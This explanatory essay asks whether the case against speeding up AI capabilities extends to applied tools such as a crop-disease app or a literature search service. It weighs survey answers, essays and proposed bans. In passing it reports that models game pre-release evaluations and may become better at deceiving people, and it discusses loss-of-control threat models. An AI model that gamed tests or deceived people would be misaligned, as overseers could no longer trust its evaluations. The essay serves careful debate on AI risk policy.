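# Does the case against advancing AI capabilities extend to applied tools?

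## The argument against capabilities work and the tools in question

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, such as writing working software or reading an X-ray, as distinct from whether it does what people want. Many people who fear that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe think nobody should do work that makes AI more capable. They usually have in mind the researchers and engineers behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a few companies build at great cost. Far more people build, sell, fund or pay for applied tools. These products and services use AI for a particular purpose, such as searching scientific papers or helping a doctor with a diagnosis, and their makers do not intend to advance the frontier. Whether the objection also applies to people involved with applied tools depends on the reasoning behind it and on what "more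 capable" means.

### The general argument

The case against capabilities work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Very powerful AI may cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. The means of making such AI safe are behind the growth of what AI can do.
3. Faster growth in capabilities leaves less time for the means of safety to catch up.
4. So people who want to avoid the catastrophe should not speed that growth up.

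Prominent researchers believe the danger is real. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected powerful AI to arrive fairly gradually and to be made safe, but in September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported his warning and also that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers 10% a reasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, but the argument requires only that the risk be too large to ignore.

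People often describe the danger in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They call their estimates of how long it will take to arrive "timelines". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that different definitions of AGI imply different timelines, and that systems short of AGI could already be dangerous in hacking, biology or persuasion. The argument therefore doesn't need a precise definition of AGI, but AGI timelines don't always show when the danger would begin.

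The claim that safety lags behind capabilities covers both alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the tests and safeguards meant to catch failures. The main recent survey of the evidence is the International AI Safety Report 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, more than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the survey, describes a gap between capabilities and safeguards and notes that the gaming of evaluations makes tests before release less reliable. Better models do not close the gap by themselves. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a language model whose improved reasoning makes it better at avoiding harmful answers but may also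 make it better at deceiving people.

The effect of losing time depends on how far safety work lags behind capabilities. Suppose a dependable way of controlling a dangerous system is eight years of work away and the system itself is six years away. The method then arrives two years late. If capabilities work brings the system forward by a year and does nothing for safety, the method arrives three years late. Had the method been only three years away, it would still have arrived in time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, compares each advance made before alignment is solved to a roll of a die, with each roll more heavily weighted towards catastrophe than the last.

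AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several replies to the claim about time: faster work now may make progress smoother or force slower progress later, and safety research may go best just before dangerous AI arrives, which would make earlier years worth little. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A commenter who disputed the LessWrong essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* agreed that less time for alignment research is bad, all else equal, and knew of nobody in the debate who thought advancing capabilities was uniformly good.

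The premises support the claim that faster progress is bad, all else equal. They leave open how much one person adds to it and whether some benefit could outweigh that addition. In practice, many people drop the qualification and follow a flat rule. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay criticizing people's withdrawal from useful work for fear of shortening timelines, describes the rule that worried people should stay out of AI capabilities as probably "the point which has the most consensus" among alignment researchers. The essay opposes the rule, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the rule's popularity, but it offers only an impression of the community, with no count.

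### Two meanings of "advancing capabilities"

People use "advancing capabilities" in two senses. In the model sense, it means making the underlying models more capable, so that a new model can solve problems the old one couldn't. In the product sense, it means making AI products more useful or valuable, possibly without changing the underlying model.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the clearest statement of the model sense of "capabilities". It uses "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making a series of decisions in typical environments. Hendrycks and Mazeika were concerned about safety research that accidentally speeds up AI. Some methods that improve a model's score on a safety measure also raise its general capabilities, and they call this unintended rise a capabilities externality.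 They ask researchers to measure it by checking whether a new method also improves results on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or Atari video games. Researchers can then aim for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

The builder of an applied tool can also use this test, and most applied tools would pass it easily. A better screen layout for doctors, for example, does not raise any model's ImageNet score. But the test measures only a method's effect on a model, so a product that used no new technique would also pass, even if it sent a large sum every month to a company training the next frontier model.

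The product sense concerns use and value, which can change separately from ability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns against confusing capability with productivity or social value, since a system may do well on technical tests without bringing a proportional economic benefit. A product can also become far more valuable while the model hardly changes, and ChatGPT is the best-known case. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalled in January 2023 that the model behind it had been in the company's API (the paid connection through which other firms' software sends requests to a model) for about ten months before the product came out. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI had kept urging outside developers to build a dialogue product, and built one itself when they did not. By that account, the release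 was an enormous advance in the product sense, though it added little in the model sense. ChatGPT is not an applied tool as defined here, however, because its maker means to advance the frontier. In the same interview, Altman described products as "tactics" in the service of building AGI.

Whether the argument covers applied tools depends on which sense of "capabilities" is meant. In the model sense, the third premise is close to a truism: if models become abler sooner, there is less time before they become dangerously able. A crop-disease app then falls outside the argument, because it makes no general model abler. In the product sense, the conclusion does cover the app, but the third premise is a factual claim that needs evidence. A more useful product shortens the time available only if it brings something to the people who build stronger models, such as money, data, techniques or investor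 interest. Someone who accepts the premise in the model sense and then applies the conclusion in the product sense has skipped that step. The argument is a real one when the step is included, and its strength will vary from tool to tool.

Agents make it harder to separate capabilities work from applied tools. A scaffold is software that prompts a model in steps, gives it tools and passes results on, without changing the model itself. A language model agent is a language model inside a scaffold that lets it carry out long tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the model, which generates outputs, from the agent, which also selects and carries out actions, and from the deployed service, with its infrastructure and permissions. Autonomy, memory and access to resources depend on the whole system, so nobody can determine them by examining the model alone. *Frontier AI Safety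 and Governance 2026* (2026) counts agents built on frontier models as frontier AI. It sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and the boundary shifts with a system's tools and permissions. On that definition, a programmer can advance frontier AI without changing a model's internals.

### Five tools, from a phone app to training tasks

Five invented examples cover most of the range of applied work. They differ in what, if anything, reaches the companies at the frontier.

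Of the tools in question, a crop-disease classifier has the weakest link to advancing AI capabilities. A small team trains a modest neural network on photographs of diseased leaves, and a farmer runs it offline on a phone to find out what is wrong with the cassava. The network does nothing else. It uses an ordinary technique and sends no fees or requests to frontier companies. Any remaining effect on capabilities is remote, such as through a slightly better public opinion of AI.

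The next example is a hospital tool that drafts discharge summaries with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The hospital runs the model on its own computers, so patient records stay in the building and the developer earns nothing per summary. But the hospital still buys or rents chips, and the tool's success may encourage others to buy AI products.

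When a researcher asks a literature search service a question, the service finds relevant papers and uses a frontier model to extract their findings. It pays a frontier company directly for each request to the model's API. The payment is for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. But the company can move money between uses, so some of it may fund training. Depending on the contract, the company may also learn something from the requests.

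When a programmer releases a general agent scaffold for free, technique matters more than money. The scaffold lets any language model break a job into steps, search the web, run code and check its own results. The programmer may never earn or pay anything, but anyone can attach the scaffold to the strongest model available, and frontier companies can copy whatever works.

Training tasks sold to frontier companies have the strongest link to capabilities work. For example, a firm might write thousands of accounting problems, each with an automatic check of the answer. A frontier company then uses them for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The firm's staff may think of themselves as accountants, but their product exists to make frontier models more capable. It therefore advances capabilities in the model sense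 and barely fits the definition of an applied tool, but it is useful as an extreme case for comparison.

The order is rough. Somebody worried mainly about money would consider the search service a worse case than the free scaffold, while somebody worried about techniques would consider the scaffold worse. Scale matters too, since a search service with five million subscribers differs far more from one with fifty than many neighbouring examples differ from each other. A tool's place in the order can also change, for example if the hospital switches to a frontier model through an API next year because the summaries are better.

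### Effective altruism and the 80,000 Hours survey

Much of the written debate comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out where their money and working time will do the most good. They tend to judge a choice by its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. Many came to see AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems, and some wanted to work on preventing it. That raised an awkward question early on, because many of the ways to learn the necessary skills were jobs that also made AI more capable.

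In October 2022, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that grew out of the movement, published *Anonymous advice*, a collection of answers to whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance AI capabilities. Benjamin Hilton wrote it up. The organisation approached 22 people it thought would know most about the issue and knew to hold a range of views, and eleven replied. It printed all eleven answers in full and without names, after minor edits for clarity, and said that they did not represent its own position. The answers range in length from one sentence to many paragraphs. The organisation later drew on them, and on a follow-up survey, for the career review *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*.

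The replies are good evidence that informed people disagreed widely, and they give the reasons on each side in the respondents' own words. They cannot show how common each view was. 80,000 Hours picked people partly for their variety, so a count of the answers would reflect its choices as much as opinion in the field. Half of those it approached also did not reply. If three of the eleven answers shared a view, anywhere from three to fourteen of the 22 people approached could have held it. 80,000 Hours made the more modest and more plausible claim that the answers were likely to represent the range of views in the wider group reasonably well. Anonymity probably made the answers franker, but it also stops readers from checking whether a respondent worked for a frontier company.

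The meaning of "capabilities" is again unclear here. 80,000 Hours explained advancing capabilities as making AI systems "better at some specific skills". Taken literally, that includes the crop-disease classifier, which is very good at one skill, but Hendrycks and Mazeika's notion of general capabilities excludes it. The respondents did not agree on one meaning either. One counted making AI companies look profitable among the harms to avoid, while another worried mainly about making the training of large models more efficient.

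The survey also asked about jobs, but a job at a frontier company differs from an applied tool. An engineer there gains skills and perhaps some influence over the company's conduct, and several respondents gave these as reasons to accept such a job. A laboratory that subscribes to a literature search service gains neither. The harms also differ, because the engineer contributes skilled work and the subscriber contributes a little money. A respondent could therefore consistently judge the two differently, for example by approving of the job but objecting to the subscription, or by refusing the job but not objecting to the farmer's phone.

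## The view that every application adds to the danger

The strict view objects even to a harmless tool, such as a crop-disease app, because of its effect on the wider AI industry. Money, staff and ideas move easily between AI companies, so success anywhere in the industry makes frontier work a little easier to fund and carry out. If safety research is already running late, any help to the frontier makes it later still. Holding back a harmless tool delays its benefits, and some people who needed it suffer in the meantime, but hastening an AI that nobody can control is a mistake that nobody gets to correct. On this view, a critic only has to show that a tool adds something, however small, to a harm that no ordinary benefit can make up for.

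A modest tool might speed up frontier AI in several ways:

- A tool built on a frontier model pays the model's developer for each request, and the developer can spend the money on training.
- A profitable tool persuades investors that AI pays, and some of them then back companies at the frontier.
- Success attracts new entrants, who found competing firms or move into AI from other fields.
- When a team publishes its techniques, frontier companies can copy them.
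- Users' questions and corrections are data, and a model's developer may be able to train on them.
- Applied work trains engineers whom a frontier company can later hire.

### Three strict answers

Respondents 3, 5 and 9 in the 80,000 Hours survey made the fullest case against capabilities work. Respondent 3 expected humanity to kill itself with AGI if AGI arrives well before anyone knows how to aim it, because nobody can restrain the most mistakenly optimistic developers. Respondent 3 therefore thought that capabilities work mainly brings the end closer, and that this far outweighs side benefits such as knowing what leading researchers are doing or influencing their culture. On this view, taking part also weakens the example that conscientious people set by refusing.

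Respondent 3 also gave an example in which humanity can last five years between the invention of AGI and the moment somebody destroys the world with it. In the example, one safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or ten years with one. Researchers who wait for AGI before they start will fail, because they need ten years and have only five. If they start now and work at a steady rate, they succeed only if AGI is at least ten years away, because they need to do half the work before it arrives to finish the rest in the five years after. If AGI comes one year sooner, they finish six months too late. So early years can matter even when later years are twice as productive. The example does not show whether a particular tool brings AGI closer.

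Respondent 3 ended with the rule of thumb that people should not advance capabilities, and that if they have to, they should do it in private. The exception covers only a team that focuses on alignment, understands the danger, already refuses to publish and could hold back an unsafe system. A software company that keeps its code secret for commercial reasons would not qualify. But it may not need the exception, because the argument is about work that hastens AGI, and a tool that writes better discharge summaries may not do that.

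Respondent 5 came closer to addressing applied tools. Most of the acts they condemned spread knowledge, such as publishing advances, opening models or source code, and drawing attention to techniques. Others spread enthusiasm, such as showing off exciting capabilities or making AI companies look so profitable that everyone should start one. A successful applied tool can spread enthusiasm without containing any new ideas. For example, if a diagnostics company sells its shares at a high price, investors who read the news learn that there is money in AI.

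Yet respondent 5 also told readers that AI jobs were available all over, and advised them to work for a company that won't push the edge of capabilities, open-source anything or excite new entrants. This advice is consistent with the objection only if the company attracts little attention. A company could earn steady profits that nobody hears about without breaking any of these rules, but it might break one by triumphantly announcing a funding round. Job seekers would find it hard to judge whether a company will excite new entrants, because a start-up usually needs publicity to find customers and investors, and few people can predict which product will set off a rush of new entrants.

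The advice gives odd results for some of the five example tools. It counts against the free agent scaffold, which is open, exciting to programmers and useful with any model, and against the training tasks, which directly advance frontier capabilities. But it allows the literature search service if the service stays closed and modest, even though it sends money to a frontier company every day. Read literally, the advice also rules out publishing the crop-disease team's code for farmers in other countries, though no frontier company would learn much from it. Respondent 5 summed up the rule as "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." The rule is reasonable for ideas but works poorly for a tool whose main effect is financial.

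Respondent 9 held that alignment is so far behind that any marginal slowdown of capabilities matters. This was the broadest premise, and on its own it would cover nearly every application. But respondent 9 went on to argue from the concentration of talent. The field is small, and its best researchers and engineers each account for a large share of progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both gives alignment research more time and contributes to it. If a few people account for so much of the progress, a programmer who improves a hospital's paperwork accounts for very little of it. One could still object that a gifted programmer ought to work on alignment instead, but that objection applies equally to gifted people in any other job.

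Respondent 9 also told readers to consider the team and the type of work, not just the organisation's name, because some companies with a bad reputation have teams doing useful safety work and some with a good reputation have large teams speeding up capabilities. So none of the three opposed all work in AI. Respondent 3 allowed some private research, respondent 5 recommended quiet companies and respondent 9 judged each team separately.

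### Whether small gains compound

Many people excuse capabilities work by saying that somebody else would soon have done it anyway. The 2023 Conjecture essay against accelerating AI gives three objections to this excuse.

The essay began by arguing that markets miss obvious ideas. Few researchers work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so a simple improvement could go unused for years. The essay's example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the trick for several years before it became widely known.

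If so, a game helped to advance the frontier. A critic who commented on the essay doubted this, arguing that AI companies had often discussed the idea and adopted it once models were smart enough to benefit, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines. This plausibly explains the timing, since writing out the steps helps only a model that can follow them. The critic also questioned whether training models to reason this way had brought any significant gain, but the reasoning models companies have since released show that the technique was important.

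Conjecture next claimed that small gains compound. Progress often looks exponential for a long time, so a slight push today could bring the first lethal AI significantly closer. We can check this with a simple model. Suppose AI has a capability of 1 today, doubles it every year and becomes dangerous at 64. Its capability after t years is 2^t, which reaches 64 after six years. Now suppose somebody makes a month's progress overnight. Capability after t years becomes 2^(t + 1/12), which reaches 64 after five years and eleven months. The danger and every other milestone arrive one month sooner.

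Safety researchers lose time, and that loss stays at one month even as the gap in capability grows from about 0.06 on the first day to about 1.9 five years later. The growing gap may be why the claim feels right. A different commenter pointed out that the "small" increase in the essay's graph amounted to skipping ahead by a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe, far more than any single app does.

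The result holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, whether or not the curve is exponential. A world that reaches next month's position today carries on from there and stays a month ahead. An early push can bring later advances forward by more than the time it first gained only if it also changes something other than how capable AI is.

An applied tool is most likely to add to the danger by attracting investment. Suppose a spectacular product persuades investors to permanently spend more, and the doubling time for AI capabilities falls from twelve months to eleven. If the danger is six doublings away, it would arrive in five and a half years instead of six. If it is twelve doublings away, it would arrive a year sooner. Investors might also be waiting for one convincing success, in which case the product that provides it might bring forward years of spending,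 even if the hundred products before it changed almost nothing.

Another commenter suggested hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A month's advance still brings the danger only a month closer, but a given percentage improvement brings it closer by more time if it comes early. Making AI 1% more capable removes about 1% of the time remaining, which is 36 days when the danger is ten years away and less than four days when it is one year away. On the exponential curve, the same improvement removes about five days whenever it happens.

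If a speed-up in AI progress doesn't change how fast chip factories are built and new staff are trained, part of it is later offset by slower progress, an effect known as clawback. The compounding claim is therefore weak for a tool that only makes something happen a little earlier, but much stronger for one that permanently changes how much other people invest.

Conjecture's remaining point doesn't depend on a growth model. Small contributions add up if everyone who makes one excuses it as small. If 100,000 applied tools each brought AGI forward by one minute, together they would bring it forward by 69 days. The real total would be smaller, because many tools duplicate one another and any of them might have impressed the same investors. Whether the total gives a single builder a reason to stop is a separate moral question.

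### Who has to prove what

The Conjecture essay also asked people to distrust their own reasons for advancing capabilities. Such work brings money and prestige, so people look harder for arguments that permit it. Any group can also go ahead without the others' consent, so the least cautious group tends to decide for everyone. The essay therefore demanded an overwhelming case for the benefits rather than a merely plausible one. One commenter replied that it would be strange to reject anything with a negative effect, however many positive effects it had. A defender of the essay then retreated to the milder claim that such work deserves more scrutiny.

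The milder position is fair to applied builders, who have a financial interest in believing that their tools are harmless. That interest is a reason to trust their estimates of the danger less, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. A critic of AI companies may also have become used to one answer.

Remmelt Ellen, who objected to 80,000 Hours advertising jobs at frontier companies on its job board, made a similar challenge. The organisation's career review had claimed that much of the work that makes models more useful, such as aligning existing language models, probably doesn't increase the danger. Ellen asked what the claim was based on, and also noticed that the review hedged unevenly. It stated as an opinion that a leading but careful AI project could be a huge force for good, but offered only as a guess that slower progress would be better. Ellen's main worry was that people who took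 these jobs would help the companies grow commercially and indirectly support capabilities research.

The claim in the review is easy to misread. It is most plausible as a claim about the model, since teaching a model to follow instructions may leave its knowledge and reasoning much as they were. Ellen was worried about the company, which can sell a helpful model for more than an unhelpful one and spend the difference on a stronger successor. The review and Ellen could both be right about the same piece of work. But Ellen asked for evidence without supplying any for the opposite claim, that useful work generally increases the danger.

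### What campaigners for a halt would still allow

Most of the 2025 and 2026 campaigns urging governments to stop advanced AI do not oppose applied tools, and some recommend them. Their main target is superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than people at every mental task.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission. Under the draft, research on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery and climate modelling, is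 "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The treaty's technical body could also let makers of medical technology or self-driving vehicles exceed the upper limit under supervision.

Under these rules the crop-disease team could carry on. The hospital and the search service could too, because companies could keep running existing models. The agent scaffold is a harder case. The draft does not treat prompting, or anything else that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, as a method of creating frontier models, but it also commits governments to prevent whatever materially advances towards superintelligence. It does treat generating training data as such a method, so the firm that sells training tasks would probably have to stop.

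Permission to keep running existing models may not last. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that running the models of the time did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They added that once a model could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

Other campaigns draw the line in a similar place, with less detail. PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it does not want to ban all AI, and that almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. Elsewhere it describes its aim as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development". ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that many AI systems "are benign" but that superintelligent AI is not.

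Bengio is among more than 900 people who signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They want to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. They present "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" as the better path, so they see good applied tools as part of the alternative to the race. The exemption dates back to at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* explained that the institute's proposed six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4 covered only some AI research and exempted systems already on the market.

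These exemptions show that the campaigners do not consider narrow tools dangerous in themselves, but they might still object to building one today. A search service's fees could now pay for a stronger frontier model, which the draft treaty would forbid anyone to train. A supporter of a halt can therefore want the service to be legal after the halt and still refuse to subscribe to it now. Campaigners also have a political reason to promise that useful products will survive, since they need support from people who use them.

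Some proposals are less clear about protecting tools. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the senator called in September for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

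The published summary contains no explicit exemption for narrow tools. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A crop-disease classifier is clearly outside that definition. A search service is a narrow product built on a general model, so a ban on deploying the model would stop the service too.

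Sanders had taken a blunter approach in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* describes a ban on building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects" until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The ban would apply whatever a data center's computers are used for, so it could raise costs for a diagnostic service as well as a frontier company.

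The strictest proposal comes from Stop AI, a civil resistance group that wants a permanent ban on AGI. It would destroy every model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and eventually ban any neural network trained with more than 10^12 operations. Asked whether it wants to ban all AI, the group answers "Not necessarily", and it expects these limits to leave room for some domain-specific tools. But a single H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so it would reach the cap in about a thousandth of a second. Training even the crop-disease classifier would almost certainly exceed it. Stop AI may not have intended this. It compares the cap with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, so it seems to have confused total operations with operations per second.

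Stop AI would also ban all AI-generated text, including the hospital's discharge summaries, and would let members of a profession vote to keep out AI tools that threaten their jobs. The group's reasons are deepfakes, fraud, copyright and unemployment, which have little to do with speeding up AGI and would apply just as well if frontier research had already stopped.

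## The view that small effects can be outweighed

Other people who fear an AI catastrophe object to frontier work but not to most applied tools. They agree that faster progress is bad, all else equal. But they think a project's effect on progress shrinks quickly the further it is from training frontier models, so for most applied tools an ordinary benefit, such as a saved harvest or a quicker diagnosis, outweighs the harm. They would accept a crop-disease app if it is useful, but would want a much stronger justification for work that makes frontier models cheaper to train.

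### Six questions about a project

Respondent 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey gave the fullest statement of this view. Respondent 6 thought it was probably right, on average, that capabilities work is bad because it brings AGI closer, but found the point too crude to be much help in judging a particular project. They suggested asking six questions instead:

1. Does the work bring AGI closer directly?
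2. Does it encourage other people to spend more on training large models, or to do more of the research that brings AGI closer?
3. Does it make the final approach to AGI more gradual or more abrupt?
4. Does it raise or lower the risk from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend?
5. Does it help alignment research, for example by giving researchers better models to study or to work with?
6. How will people use the work, and how much of it will its makers publish?

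A project brings AGI closer directly if it works on whatever limits progress towards AGI, which respondent 6 called AGI-bottleneck work. The largest category they saw was making it more efficient to train big models that understand the world. Researchers can do this by changing a model's design, the procedure that adjusts it during training, the precision of the arithmetic or the hardware. Even then, the effect may be small if the improvement suits only today's machines or other teams are doing very similar work. Respondent 6 did not count most academic machine learning as bottleneck work.

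Respondent 6 thought that aligning a language model could make it more useful without adding to the danger, a view also found in the career review that later drew on the survey. They saw a model's understanding of the world as a key source of the danger, and alignment training hardly improves that understanding. They even expected such work to reduce the risk, because people could use the more helpful models for alignment research and to compete with misaligned AI.

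Respondent 6 concluded that bottleneck work is probably harmful if published, though not obviously so. They advised people to avoid such work unless it clearly helps alignment or they take careful precautions, and did not accept learning or career benefits as an excuse. But they thought that work only loosely related to AGI, such as applying machine learning to a real-world problem, "deserves less scrutiny", because most of its impact probably comes from its effect on the problem and what people learn by doing it.

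Respondent 6, discussing alignment projects, gave a reason why distance from the frontier should matter so much. A single project that isn't trying to achieve something will usually contribute very little to it compared with the many projects that are. This is convincing for techniques, because frontier companies pay thousands of skilled people to look for better ways to train models, and a team writing hospital software is unlikely to find one by accident. It is less convincing for money, because a search service's fees reach the frontier company whether or not anyone intends to fund frontier research.

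The advice is also from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Teams that applied machine learning to practical problems then often trained their own small models, as the crop-disease team does. Many teams now send requests to a frontier model instead. People still call both "applying machine learning", but only the second gives a frontier company a new customer.

### One more researcher among 6,000

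Respondent 8 tried to estimate how much one extra researcher speeds up AI progress. About 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a year's work by one extra person brings AGI closer by about an hour and a half. Respondent 8 thought that somebody who understood the risks could do much more good than this does harm, by bringing ideas from other fields into safety research or by influencing what AI organisations consider acceptable.

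How much one more researcher speeds up AGI depends heavily on whom one counts as contributing to it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gives a rough, older estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. If all of them contribute, one more researcher brings AGI closer by only five or six minutes a year. But most of them probably do nothing that a frontier company would use. If only 600 people did work that mattered to the frontier, one more would bring AGI closer by more than half a day a year.

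A head count is also accurate only if everyone is equally productive, which respondent 9 denied. A researcher who achieves as much as 50 average NeurIPS authors would bring AGI closer by about three days each year. Other factors it leaves out make the true effect smaller. Extra researchers compete for the same computers and often pursue the same ideas, so 10% more people will produce less than 10% more progress. And if a company would have filled the job anyway, the person who takes it adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's.

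For applied tools, the main problem is that the figure covers only research labour. A search company founder who never writes a paper adds nothing to the 6,000, but the company could still pay a frontier developer millions of dollars a year.

Respondent 8 said that the argument did not apply to big actors such as significant labs or funders. They didn't explain why, but possibly because these actors' effects aren't small. A foundation that pays for 600 extra researchers increases the total by a tenth. Respondent 8 had also argued that one more person hardly matters because capabilities work already attracts billions of dollars, but this isn't true of a funder who supplies a good part of that money. The same limit should apply to buyers of applied tools. One hospital's choice of software makes almost no difference to a frontier company's income, but a national health service choosing for every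 hospital might make a noticeable difference.

Respondent 8 also relied on the belief that shortening timelines "today" reduced safety only a little compared with how much being better prepared near the critical period would improve it. This was more plausible in 2022. Researchers such as Christiano now expect a loss of control very soon, so the critical period, when lost time matters more, may already have begun.

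Another of respondent 8's arguments, that the line between safety and capabilities is often too blurred to guide action because the same research can serve both, has held up better. Even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of later trouble or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Respondent 8 expected several fields that looked like capabilities work, including security and human-AI interaction, to become a critical part of safety. Someone who builds a diagnostic aid will learn a good deal about when doctors trust a machine too much, which may be useful elsewhere.

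### Conditions on the benefits

Respondent 10 thought that effective altruists worried too much about speeding up capabilities. They agreed that doing so was bad, all else equal, but thought one engineer's effect was usually small and easy to outweigh, for example by helping an organisation do better safety research or by gaining skills and connections. Their conditions were that employees should pay attention to what their company does and speak up when uncomfortable, while spending at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, since criticism counts for more from a high performer. Employees should also avoid becoming so dependent on the job, financially or psychologically, that they can't leave.

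An applied company could adopt similar conditions. For example, the search service could keep its software compatible with several suppliers' models, so it can drop a supplier that behaves recklessly.

Respondent 11 cared less about speed than about trust between the leading companies. They thought the risk depended mainly on whether the first two to five companies to develop transformative AI could deal with one another and the public in good faith, and so agree on rules to stop many smaller companies from doing something rash. A job in capabilities at a large company could therefore be worthwhile if the employee improved those relations.

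Respondent 11 suggested a unit for the improvement. An employee makes a 1% contribution by honestly causing one company to lower by 1% its estimate of the chance that a rival will turn on it after getting transformative AI first. Respondent 11 considered 1% significant, thought 0.1% might be too little to justify the job, and called 10% more than enough. It is hard to see how anyone could measure such a change, and respondent 11 told people who couldn't judge their own effect to stay out of capabilities research.

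The advice for small companies was simpler and closer to the case of applied tools. Respondent 11 thought that work on "rudimentary AI capabilities" was probably fine if it did not advance the state of the art or undermine large companies' efforts to stop harmful technology from spreading. Copying GPT-4 and releasing it without OpenAI's safeguards was their example of undermining those efforts. By this standard, the hospital has done nothing wrong by running an open-weight model, though the developer that published the model might have.

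### An estimate of harm as a share of benefit

The survey's respondents mostly weighed harm against benefit by judgement. A commenter on Conjecture's essay, probably Christiano, whose arguments the essay had criticised, tried to do it with numbers. The commenter wanted to know whether safety researchers should avoid projects that might make AI more capable by accident, and used three factors:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a fraction of all AI researchers. The commenter put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines such work.
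- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities by accident, as a fraction of what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10.

Suppose all the safety researchers work for a month and advance safety research by a month. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have advanced capabilities by roughly A months. Their safety work accidentally advances capabilities by a fraction B of that, or A × B months, and each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. The harm as a share of the benefit is A × B × C. If A is 1%, B is 0.1 and C is 10, the share is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01, or 1%. If A is 10% instead, the share is 10%.

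The commenter thought this range was too high. When they chose 10 for C, they had allowed for many things besides safety research that make the world safer, but had treated capabilities research as the only thing that brings AGI closer. They put its true share below 30%, because growth in computing power, experience with products and the training of more skilled people also shorten timelines. Multiplying the range by 0.3 gives 0.3% to 3%, and the commenter settled on about 1%.

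The commenter also warned that avoiding risky topics would itself harm safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the rest, and the commenter guessed that the loss would be at least two to four times worse than doing 30% less work.

Later head counts fit the commenter's range for A fairly well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people do technical safety work, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 do non-technical work. The 600 are about 0.6% to 0.7% of the estimated number of academic AI researchers, and 10% of respondent 8's 6,000 conference authors. These counts come from different years, so the percentages are only a rough check.

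B is much harder to settle. The commenter believed that many people in AI safety would put it at 100%, or at ten times that for good alignment work. The higher figure means that alignment researchers advance capabilities more by accident than they could on purpose, which could happen if thinking about alignment gave them unusually good ideas. The commenter's final 1% becomes 10% if B is 100%, and 100% if B is 1,000%, in which case the harm cancels the whole benefit.

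The estimate compares one effect on AI risk with another, but the benefit of a crop-disease app is mostly the cassava it saves. The estimate therefore doesn't show that an applied tool does harm worth 1% of its benefit, and such a tool needs its own figures for both. The commenter's correction also counts against applied work, because if experience with products shortens timelines, product makers are responsible for some of the shortening.

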